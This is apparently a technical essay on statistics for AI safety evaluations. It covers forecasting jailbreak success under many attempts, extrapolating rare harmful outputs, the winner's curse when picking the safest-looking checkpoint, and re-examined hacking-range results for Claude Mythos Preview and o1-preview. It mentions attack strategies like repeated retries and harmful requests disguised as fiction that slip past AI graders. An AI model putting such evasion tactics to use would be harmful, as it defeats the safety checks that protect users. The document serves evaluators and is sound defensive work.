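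McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed budget across ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one long run. This raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did worse. Those scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which assumes someone can recognise the right answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often cannot identify the right answer among their own attempts, which limits what parallel attempts achieve. This matters less for exploits, because an attacker can try each one to see if it works.

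All these results come from fairly simple set-ups. McFadyen and colleagues used one general scaffold throughout and describe their scores as a lower bound, so a flat curve may mean only that this scaffold has reached its limit.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

An attacker can try the same thing thousands of times, while evaluators can afford perhaps a hundred attempts at each item. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

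1 − (1 − p)^N

The average success rate per attempt is not enough to predict the share of items on which an attacker will succeed at least once. If the average is 1% because every item has a 1% chance, the attacker will succeed on nearly all of them within 1,000 attempts. But the average is also 1% if attempts always succeed on one item in a hundred and never on the others, and then the share stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. The prediction depends on how success rates vary across items, and above all on how many items have a small but nonzero chance.

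Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate those differences with a method called SABER. They make n attempts at each item, count the successes, and find the Beta(α, β) distribution under which those counts are most probable. This distribution describes how much the items differ from one another, whereas the forecasters' prior, also a Beta distribution, described uncertainty about a single average rate.

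Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of items that still have no success after N attempts:

U(N) = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N this is close to a power law:

U(N) ≈ [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The larger α is, the faster the remaining items yield. Feng and colleagues usually got the best predictions by starting from the share S(n) that they had actually observed after n attempts. Dividing the power law at N by the power law at n removes β, leaving

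S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

Suppose at least one attempt has succeeded on 40% of items after 100 attempts each, and the fitted α is 0.3. The share of items without a success is 60%, and (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. With an α of 0.1, the forecast would be 52%. Two models with the same score at 100 attempts can therefore pose quite different risks at 1,000.

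Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of two models, three automated attackers and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate straight into the formula for N attempts, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. In one combination, 92.6% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

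Ranking attackers by single attempts can mislead. In the same data, one attacker did worse than another against a particular model on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

That is a good record, but SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, so its errors, though small, mostly made the models look safer than they were. Every true rate in the test was also above 72%, so Feng and colleagues showed that they could predict how fast weak defences fail, which is easier than predicting whether a model that has resisted nearly everything will ever fail.

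The method also needs more data than the phrase "small budget" suggests, since 100 attempts at each of 159 requests is 15,900 attempts. That is cheap for short chat answers, but at AISI's average of $10 per long hacking run it would cost $159,000. Smaller samples were sometimes still useful. In one combination, ten attempts per request predicted the rate at 50 attempts to within 0.25 points, compared with an error of 22.7 points for the simple method. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error at 1,000 attempts rose to 2.9 points.

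Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted the same kind of distribution to capabilities as well as risks. The more common method, drawing a straight line through the early results on logarithmic axes, often goes wrong, partly because the points all come from the same attempts and so are not independent. The early part of the curve also depends mostly on fairly easy items, while the later part depends on the hardest ones, and a small sample contains little information about those. They therefore recommend giving each new attempt to the item that looks hardest so far, since whether a model solves an easy item 25% or 75% of the time makes almost no difference to the forecast for 1,000 attempts.

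### When these forecasts fail

A Beta distribution gives every item some chance of success, so SABER's basic formula predicts that all of them yield in the end. Some may never do so, for example because a filter blocks the request every time. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of items has no chance at all:

S(N) = (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α))

The risk then levels off at 1 − π. But an item that has failed 100 times may have no chance of success or a chance of one in 10,000, and evaluators can hardly tell which from the counts, so they need some other basis for choosing π.

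The Beta shape can also be wrong in ways the data do not reveal. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that even with unlimited items, n attempts per item generally cannot determine the success rate for more than n attempts unless the evaluator assumes something about the shape. An item with a one-in-500 chance of success per attempt will fail all 16 attempts about 97% of the time, and an item with a one-in-50,000 chance will almost always do so. Within 1,000 attempts, the first succeeds at least once 86% of the time and the second only 2%.

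Singh and Singh measured how widely forecasts from few attempts can vary, using public records in which models had attempted each problem 10,000 times. They worked out every forecast consistent with what 16 attempts per problem would show. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could have been from 0.003% to 7.6%, a range of more than 2,600-fold. In the full record, it was 3.1%. In the best of their four cases, the range was 1.5-fold. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to about 3% or less in all four cases.

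They also fitted Beta distributions to the same records. In three cases the fitted curve predicted too many unsolved problems, which would be falsely reassuring for a dangerous capability. In the fourth it predicted too few, by a factor of at least 85. One problem in that set had a success rate of 0.13% while all the others were above 20%, and a smooth Beta curve cannot represent a single item so far from the rest. An evaluator should therefore state that a SABER forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and report it alongside the range that the counts alone allow.

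The red team's test is an extreme case, because it made only one attempt at each task. The team can use such data to estimate the average solve rate, but not how much the rate varies between tasks. Suppose the true average is 6.7%, the estimate from a perfect set-up. The share of tasks that an attacker could solve within 100 independent attempts might then be anywhere from 6.7% to 99.9%. The team cannot use SABER to narrow this range, because it had no successes to fit. Testing more tasks would make the estimate of the average more precise, but the team would need to repeat attempts at the same tasks to learn how many an attacker could solve by retrying.

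Both Beta methods assume that each attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts that learn from earlier ones. But skilled attackers learn, as do agents that read an error message and try something else, so their success rates may climb faster than forecast. The fitted values apply only to one set of items, one attacker and one grader, so evaluators have to estimate them again if any of these changes.

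### Forecasting rare behaviour across many requests

SABER predicts what happens when somebody repeats the same requests. But a model with millions of users will receive far more kinds of request than any test contains, and the worst of them may be much worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how bad the worst request will be.

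They begin with the elicitation probability of each request, meaning the probability that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives information even when every sampled answer was harmless, because a request with a chance of one in a thousand is more worrying than one with a chance of one in a billion. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then at the top of the range

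log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests, they look for the score that only one request in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) equal to 1/n gives

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts this score back into a probability. In practice, −log p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold.

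Suppose the fitted line gives the worst of 100 requests a one in 10^6 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 a one in 10^4 chance. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The exponent falls to 2.67 for 10,000 requests, or about one in 460, and to 1.78 for 100,000, or about one in 60. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no dangerous answers.

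The risk also accumulates over requests that are individually unlikely to cause harm. The probability that at least one answer among n requests shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and Jones and colleagues found that it can be high even when no single request has a high probability.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). A developer could use such a forecast to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a thousand, but not to tell 5% from 10%.

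Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. When Jones and colleagues counted useful instructions in any wording, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per request. In that smaller experiment, their predictions of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in three cases out of four. A hacking task that takes thousands of steps has no fixed sentence to look for, and hundreds of runs per task would cost too much for most red teams.

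The line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual test requests can tilt it. The method also assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same population, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new purposes for it. A small trial release can make the test requests more realistic, although real use may still change later. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each substance to check their forecasts, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day. A forecast for that scale would have to extend the line to at least 10,000 times as many requests.

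## The winner's curse when the safest-looking checkpoint is chosen

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and a developer can test several of them and release the one with the lowest measured rate of harm. This is a reasonable way to choose, but the released model's true rate of harm will usually be higher than the measured one.

A checkpoint that solves 10% of attack tasks like the red team's, the rate at which the developer becomes concerned, has a 12% chance of failing all 20 tasks in a test. If the developer tests eight such checkpoints, each on its own 20 tasks, the chance that at least one fails all 20 is about 65%. Someone who reads only "0 of 20" for the released checkpoint cannot tell whether it was the only one tested or the safest-looking of eight.

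### Why the lowest score is too low

A checkpoint's measured harm rate is its true rate plus an error that depends on which prompts the evaluators drew and which answers the model happened to give. For any single checkpoint, these errors average to zero over many tests. But an error that makes a checkpoint look safer also makes it more likely to be chosen, so the chosen checkpoint's measured rate is, on average, lower than its true rate.

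*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The name "winner's curse" comes from bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

Suppose three options have equal value and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option then appears, on average, 0.85 better than it is. If the true values differ, the best option is chosen more often and the bias shrinks, but only slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures, which overstated how fast it shrinks. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but should still expect the chosen option to be 0.54 worse than estimated,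 rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

The bias grows with the number of options. With 30 equal options, it is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average size of the effect:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. For harm rates, the formula gives how much the chosen checkpoint's score overstates its safety.

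The lowest of K scores lies, on average, σκ below the group's average. If true differences between checkpoints account for only a share h² of the variance in scores, then on average only that share of the winner's lead is real, and the remaining (1 − h²)σκ is luck. This assumes that true rates and errors are roughly normal and that the errors are independent. The value of κ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16, so most of the bias comes from the first few candidates.

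### Eight checkpoints with 100 prompts each

Suppose a developer has eight checkpoints whose true rates of harmful answers average 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Evaluators give each checkpoint 100 prompts. The sampling variance of a measured rate is about 0.05 × 0.95 / 100, which is 4.75 in squared percentage points. The real variance is 1, so

σ = √(1 + 4.75) = 2.40 points

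h² = 1 / 5.75 = 0.17

The lowest measured rate should be about 5 − 2.40 × 1.42, or 1.6%, which is 3.4 points below the average. Only 17% of that gap reflects a real difference, so the checkpoint's true rate averages about 4.4%, which is 2.8 points higher than its measured rate.

The normal formula is only approximate here because harm counts are whole numbers and cannot fall below zero. An exact calculation can model the true rates with a Beta(23.7, 450.3) distribution, which has the same mean and spread. The number of harmful answers in 100 then has a beta-binomial distribution. The expected lowest count among eight checkpoints is the sum, over j from 1 to 100, of the eighth power of the probability that a checkpoint has at least j harmful answers. This sum is 1.95, so the chosen checkpoint has an average measured rate of 1.95% and an average true rate of (23.7 + 1.95) / 574, or 4.47%. The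 gap between them is 2.5 points, slightly smaller than the normal formula gave.

Suppose the developer will release a checkpoint only if its measured rate is below 3%. About 71% of the time, at least one of the eight checkpoints passes, although only about one checkpoint in a hundred has a true rate that low.

More prompts help in two ways, because they reduce the luck in the scores and also make it easier to find a checkpoint that really is safer. The formula gives these averages for the same eight checkpoints:

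| Prompts per checkpoint | Lowest measured rate | True rate of that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 400 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Unlimited | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the decision to pick the lowest score is sound and only the estimate of its value is too optimistic. The lowest score is still the best choice when every checkpoint has the same sample size and prior, but it may not be when sample sizes differ. Under the Beta prior in this example, a checkpoint with no harmful answers in 20 has an estimated rate of 4.8%, while one with two in 200 has an estimated rate of 3.8%, so the developer should prefer the second.

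Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two errors that are easy to confuse. In the formula's version of the example, the winner's measured rate of 1.6% is 2.8 points below its own true rate, but only 2.0 points below the 3.6% that the truly safest of the eight checkpoints would average. They call the 0.8-point difference regret, meaning the increase in the true rate from picking the wrong checkpoint. Someone deciding whether a release is safe needs the 2.8-point figure, because the winner is the checkpoint that will be released.

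### What two studies of AI systems measured

Hu and Tang studied systems that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. In each round, a small language model saw its current instruction and some of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The system scored these on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 held-out items.

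In a study whose design they fixed in advance, they ran this loop on three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score on those items exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 items showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two sorting tasks, even though held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

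Hu and Tang also tested the formula. They divided held-out items into two parts, picked each round's best candidate on one part and compared its lead over the other candidates on both. With 16 items, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the setting. Across samples of 8 to 256 items, the formula's prediction of this share was off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. It overestimated the share when a few disastrous rewrites widened the spread of scores. A developer could make the same mistake by including one badly broken checkpoint when estimating how much its checkpoints differ, since that checkpoint reveals little about the differences among the good ones.

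Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 completed fine-tuning runs, most of them on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. The median accuracy gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, which suggested that choosing well could improve accuracy. They split the test questions in half, picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points higher on the other half.

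Larger selection sets helped only a little. Across 60 of the mathematics runs, using about 310 questions instead of 32 to choose the checkpoint improved accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. With the larger set, the gain over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. In twelve new runs on common-sense questions, with 1,024 selection questions, the gain was 0.09 points, and the interval also included zero. Chang and colleagues treat these comparisons as unresolved because the intervals allow for a small benefit or a small loss.

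Both studies measured accuracy, so applying them to safety is an inference. Selection biases harm scores in the same way as accuracy scores, but the size of the bias depends on h², which could be quite different for harm. Safety training can quickly change how often a model refuses, which would make the differences between checkpoints larger and more of the winner's lead real. But harmful answers are often rare, and a test of 100 prompts that produces only two or three of them can barely rank the checkpoints. A developer can find out which effect is larger by testing the checkpoints of one earlier run on several thousand prompts each.

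### Similar checkpoints and reused prompts

Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, especially if the developer saved them close together, so selecting among them is less useful. If the real spread in the worked example were 0.3 points instead of 1, the winner would have a measured rate of about 1.9% and a true rate of about 4.9%. Choosing from eight checkpoints would have improved the true rate by less than a tenth of a point.

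Giving every checkpoint the same prompts reduces the winner's curse. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy prompts, all the checkpoints look safer and none gains an advantage. In Hu and Tang's version of the formula, only the error specific to each candidate counts towards σ and h². If half of the error variance in the example were shared, the overstatement would fall from 2.8 points to 1.8, and the winner's true rate would improve from 4.4% to 4.2%. Evaluators should therefore compare checkpoints on identical prompts. However, the shared error remains in the winner's score and could shift the measured rate by a point or two in either direction, which comparing the checkpoints cannot reveal.

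That shared error becomes more serious when a developer reuses the same prompts to test each checkpoint between rounds of training, because the bias can build up over many decisions. In Hu and Tang's loops, after 11 to 20 rounds, inflation exceeded that of the starting instruction by 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with 256.

Luck in the current checkpoint's score also distorts later comparisons. If that checkpoint scored well partly by luck on these particular prompts, a new checkpoint that is slightly safer may still score worse, and the developer will reject it. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". They found signs of it, since the measured gains from later replacements were inflated less than the formula predicted, but their experiments did not isolate the cause. Drawing new selection items each round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they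 tried it.

The winner's curse can arise even when only one new checkpoint is compared with the current one. Suppose the new checkpoint is worse by one standard error of the comparison. It will still score better about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured advantage will overstate the true difference by about 1.5 standard errors on average. A developer that keeps only the updates that pass will therefore record some updates as improvements even though they made the model worse.

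### The best of many elicitation set-ups

When evaluators look for the highest score instead of the lowest, the same bias makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A red team may try several elicitation set-ups and report the one that worked best. Suppose it tries eight set-ups on 20 tasks each, and every set-up has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the best set-up will solve about four tasks on average. The red team would report about 20%, which matches the forecast but is twice the true rate.

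Automated prompt optimisers show the effect on a larger scale. Hu and Tang ran one called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a program's instructions and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. With 16 validation items, GEPA reported an improvement of 18.8 points on the bank queries, but the held-out improvement was 1.2 points. On sorting questions by type, it reported 38.8 points, and the held-out improvement was 19.2. The search found better instructions for sorting questions, but nobody could have told from the validation scores alone which task had improved.

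This bias affects the estimated rate, but a genuine success still proves the capability, however many set-ups the red team tried first. Evaluators also can't count on the bias to cancel the elicitation gap, because the bias depends on the number and similarity of the set-ups, while the gap depends on how good the best one is. They should keep searching for better set-ups, then measure the best one on tasks not used in the search.

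### Dawid's argument that no correction is needed

In 1994 the statistician A. P. Dawid argued that Bayesians need not correct for selection. His reason, quoted in Senn's *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), was that posterior distributions "are already fully conditioned on the data". An evaluator who has all eight scores already knows which is lowest, so learning that the developer chose that checkpoint adds no information.

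In the worked example, a checkpoint with two harmful answers in 100 has an estimated rate of (23.7 + 2) / 574, or 4.5%. That estimate is right whether the evaluator picked the checkpoint in advance or chose it because it looked safest of eight. Senn illustrated this with simulated drugs in groups of ten, where most of the variation in measured scores was noise. One extra unit of measured effect corresponded to about 0.2 units of true effect, both for drugs picked at random and for the winners of each group, so ordinary shrinkage had already corrected for the winners' luck.

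The argument depends on the prior being right, and selection makes errors in the prior matter more. Suppose the evaluator in the example has the correct average of 5% but believes that the checkpoints' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 1. For a checkpoint picked at random, the estimates still average 5%, because the high and low errors cancel. They don't cancel for the winner, which nearly always has a low score, so its estimated rate averages 3.0% while its true rate averages 4.5%.

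A prior can also be wrong about how the checkpoints are related. Suppose the red team's checkpoint, which failed all 20 attack tasks, was the safest-looking of eight, and the other seven solved 16 of their 140 tasks. If the evaluator gives each checkpoint its own independent Beta(2,8) prior, the other seven results don't affect the estimate for this one. Its estimated solve rate is 6.7%, and the probability that the rate exceeds 10% is 20%, as before. If the checkpoints are so alike that they share one solve rate, the evaluator should count all 160 attempts. The posterior is then Beta(18,152), which gives an estimate of 10.6% and a probability of about 57% that the rate exceeds 10%. The truth is probably between these extremes, which partial pooling can represent.

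Senn found the same sensitivity to the prior with drugs from one chemical family and called it "disturbing". According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), Dawid thought such problems come from a poorly specified prior and do not count against Bayesian updating. That is a fair defence of the theory, but an evaluator with a short forecasting record cannot be sure that their prior is right.

Dawid's argument also requires the evaluator to see all the scores. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, worked out the bias when the evaluator sees only the winner's score. One of their examples has ten treatments, with half the variation in their true effects common to all ten. For a winner that measured 3.25, the shrunken estimate based on its own score is 0.65, but the correct estimate, given that it beat nine others, is 0.40. The bias runs the other way if the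 errors are more strongly correlated than the true effects, which could happen when similar prompts dominate a test. An outsider who knows only the released checkpoint's score therefore cannot be certain whether to adjust the estimate up or down, so the developer should publish the results for every checkpoint it compared.

Selective reporting of repeated tests causes a related problem. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes work by Mandel and Rinott on experiments that scientists report only if they produce at least two successes. The usual posterior needs adjustment if the success rate is the same in every experiment, but not if each experiment has a newly drawn rate. It therefore needs adjustment when a developer tests one checkpoint repeatedly and reports only the good results, because the checkpoint's success rate is the same in every test.

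### Comparing the remedies

For the eight checkpoints in the example, exact calculation gives these averages:

| Method | Reported harm rate | True harm rate of the chosen checkpoint | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the lowest score | 2.0% | 4.5% | 800 |
| Shrink it, using the correct prior | 4.5% | 4.5% | 800 |
| Shrink it, assuming three times the real spread | 3.0% | 4.5% | 800 |
| Choose with 50 prompts each, then retest the winner on 400 new ones | 4.6% | 4.6% | 800 |
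| Choose with 100 prompts each, then retest the winner on 400 new ones | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1,200 |

Shrinkage needs no extra prompts, but it requires a good estimate of how much the checkpoints' true scores vary, and eight scores are too few to estimate this well. In more than 40% of comparisons like this example, the measured scores would vary less than chance alone predicts, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the checkpoints were identical. Earlier runs with larger samples would give a better estimate. Hu and Tang found that shrinking each accepted gain, using estimates from the loop's own data, nearly removed the average overstatement across 151 runs with 16 items. In individual settings, errors still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

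Companies that run thousands of online experiments have far more data for estimating a prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Meta that adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment. The paper reports less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods, even when the method's assumptions were substantially wrong. But abundant data do not always make up for a poor prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) simulated the choice of American neighbourhoods with the best prospects for poor children. Shrinkage with a normal prior produced intervals that contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the urban area.

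A held-out retest needs no prior. The evaluators fix their choice, draw new prompts and measure the winner again, so the retest has no selection bias. With 400 new prompts, the standard error in the example is about 1 percentage point. Hu and Tang tried a small version, scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items the loop had never used. This took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many gains that developers hope to measure.

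Sample splitting fits the retest into the original budget by using some of the data to choose and the rest to measure, but choosing with less data tends to make the choice worse. In a simulation by Andrews and colleagues, based on a job-training trial at 13 sites, choosing with half the data reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than 25%. In the checkpoint example, choosing with 50 prompts per checkpoint instead of 100 loses about 30% of the benefit of selection, but the full benefit was only half a point, so the loss is 0.16 points. An unbiased estimate of the harm rate is worth more to the developer than that. Only the chosen checkpoint needs the second measurement, so all 400 remaining prompts can go to it.

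Andrews and colleagues developed inference on winners, a method that corrects the original score without new data or a prior. Its conditional version calculates how probable the winner's score would be for each possible true value, given that this option beat the others. If the winner only just beat the runner-up, its score could be almost entirely luck, and the interval becomes very wide. In the neighbourhood data, the average interval grew from 1.13 percentile points of adult income to 21.46. A hybrid version, which Andrews and colleagues recommend for most purposes, gave 3.58. The method relies on roughly normal estimates, so it is a doubtful choice when the winner has only two harmful answers in 100.

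Andrews and colleagues also show that the winner's curse does not explain every disappointing retest. At the best site in the job-training trial, the programme had raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried it at 12 new sites, earnings fell by $1,135 on average. But correcting for the winner's curse hardly changed the original estimate, because the site's lead was large compared with its error, so Andrews and colleagues concluded that something else must have differed. If a checkpoint's shrunken estimate is 4.5% and a retest on 400 prompts gives 10%, the evaluators should check whether the model, the prompts or the grading has changed.

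No correction was best in all of Berman and colleagues' simulations. When the options were nearly equal, the least biased method was cross-fitting, a form of sample splitting in which the analyst selects an option on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected score did best. Neighbouring checkpoints are probably closer to the nearly equal case.

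These methods improve the estimate but cannot make the chosen checkpoint safer, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. Hu and Tang saw this in practice. A rule that accepted a new instruction only if it also won on a second set of items finished 1.6 points (standard error 1.2) below the simple rule of keeping whichever instruction scored better.

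A retest also loses its value if it becomes another round of selection. This happens when the winner does badly on the new prompts and the developer tries the runner-up, then the third checkpoint, until one passes. The developer can still switch checkpoints, but it then needs another set of prompts to measure the one it settles on.

Retesting on new prompts does not correct errors in the grading. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates matching refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. Evaluations based on a predictive model still showed employment gains of around 60%. The paper also shows that splitting the data does not cure this kind of error, because the models used to choose a policy and to evaluate it can share a bias. An AI grader could cause a similar error in a safety test.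 If it misses harmful instructions written as fiction, choosing the lowest measured harm rate will favour checkpoints that give harmful answers in that form, and a retest with the same grader will confirm the result. To catch this, people need to read a random sample of the answers that the grader marked as harmless.

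## Cases where early results were overturned

A second test of a model sometimes gives a very different result from the first. Evaluators then need to find out why, because the cause determines what the first result is still worth:

| Cause | What differs between the two results | What to do with the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Only luck | Pool it with the later one |
| Weak elicitation | The prompts, tools or budget | Treat it as a lower bound |
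| A changed model | The checkpoint | Keep it for the old checkpoint and use it as a prior for the new one |
| A faulty measurement | The tasks or the scoring | Remove or re-score the affected runs |
| A changed analysis | The statistical method | Recalculate it from the same data |

Several causes can be at work in one case, and the published evidence rarely separates them completely.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

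In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack three times, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. It never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a site with operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

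The difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes in 20 attempts as given and calculates how often chance would divide them this unevenly between two groups of ten. The probability that the first group gets three or fewer is

[C(10,0)C(10,9) + C(10,1)C(10,8) + C(10,2)C(10,7) + C(10,3)C(10,6)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 = 18.5%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is 0.37. Two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons.

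The checkpoints may still differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in the older checkpoint's favour to 60 points in the newer one's. An evaluator who started with a flat prior for each solve rate would now assign a 90% probability to the newer checkpoint having the higher rate. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of this length at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 80 runs would cost about $6,800.

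The Cooling Tower result looks more like a reversal, because the simulation went from unsolved to solved. Epoch AI lists every other model, including the earlier checkpoint, at zero solves in ten attempts. But the difference between zero and three solves in ten attempts has a p-value of 0.21, and a model with a true solve rate as high as 26% could plausibly fail ten times in a row. The AI Security Institute had also warned in April that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so the first test was weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

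The two simulations together provide stronger evidence than either alone. The newer checkpoint succeeded nine times across both, and the older one three times. If the checkpoints were equally capable, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time.

Much of AISI's other evidence doesn't show how the two checkpoints differ. For example, Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend is good evidence of a large advance, but only relative to earlier models.

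Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The early checkpoint scored very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of one to five months. The later checkpoint was about seven months ahead, with an interval of three to 13 months. The index includes step counts from The Last Ones, so it is not fully independent of AISI's tests. But it also reflects large jumps on other organisations' benchmarks, including two that require models to write working exploits for real software flaws.

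Other explanations have less support. A larger token budget cannot explain the difference, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in both rounds. Cheating is also unlikely. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI staff read the transcripts behind all of AISI's published capability results and know of no successful cheating in them.

A change in the model is therefore the most likely main cause, though luck may have made the improvement on The Last Ones look larger or smaller than it was. With a flat prior, the best estimate of the solve rate is 45% if the two checkpoints share one rate, or 58% for the newer checkpoint if their rates are treated as unrelated. Few decisions would depend on which figure is right, since the older checkpoint's three successes had already proved that the model could take over such a network.

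According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partner companies received the stronger version on 7 April, the day of the announcement. AISI's first published result therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use.

Later tests confirmed that models can solve this simulation at high rates. In July, UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights, completed it in one of ten.

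### The last changes to o1-preview

An older case shows how much a model's scores can change just before release. OpenAI's *o1 system card* compares a near-final version of o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, with the final one. OpenAI gave the models 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| Test | Near-final version | Final version |
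|---|---|---|
| High-school hacking challenges | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| Collegiate hacking challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Professional hacking challenges | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 73.1% | 81% |

The laboratory test had 108 questions. If the two versions had answered separate random samples of that size, an eight-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.17. Both versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. Scores rose on several tests, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

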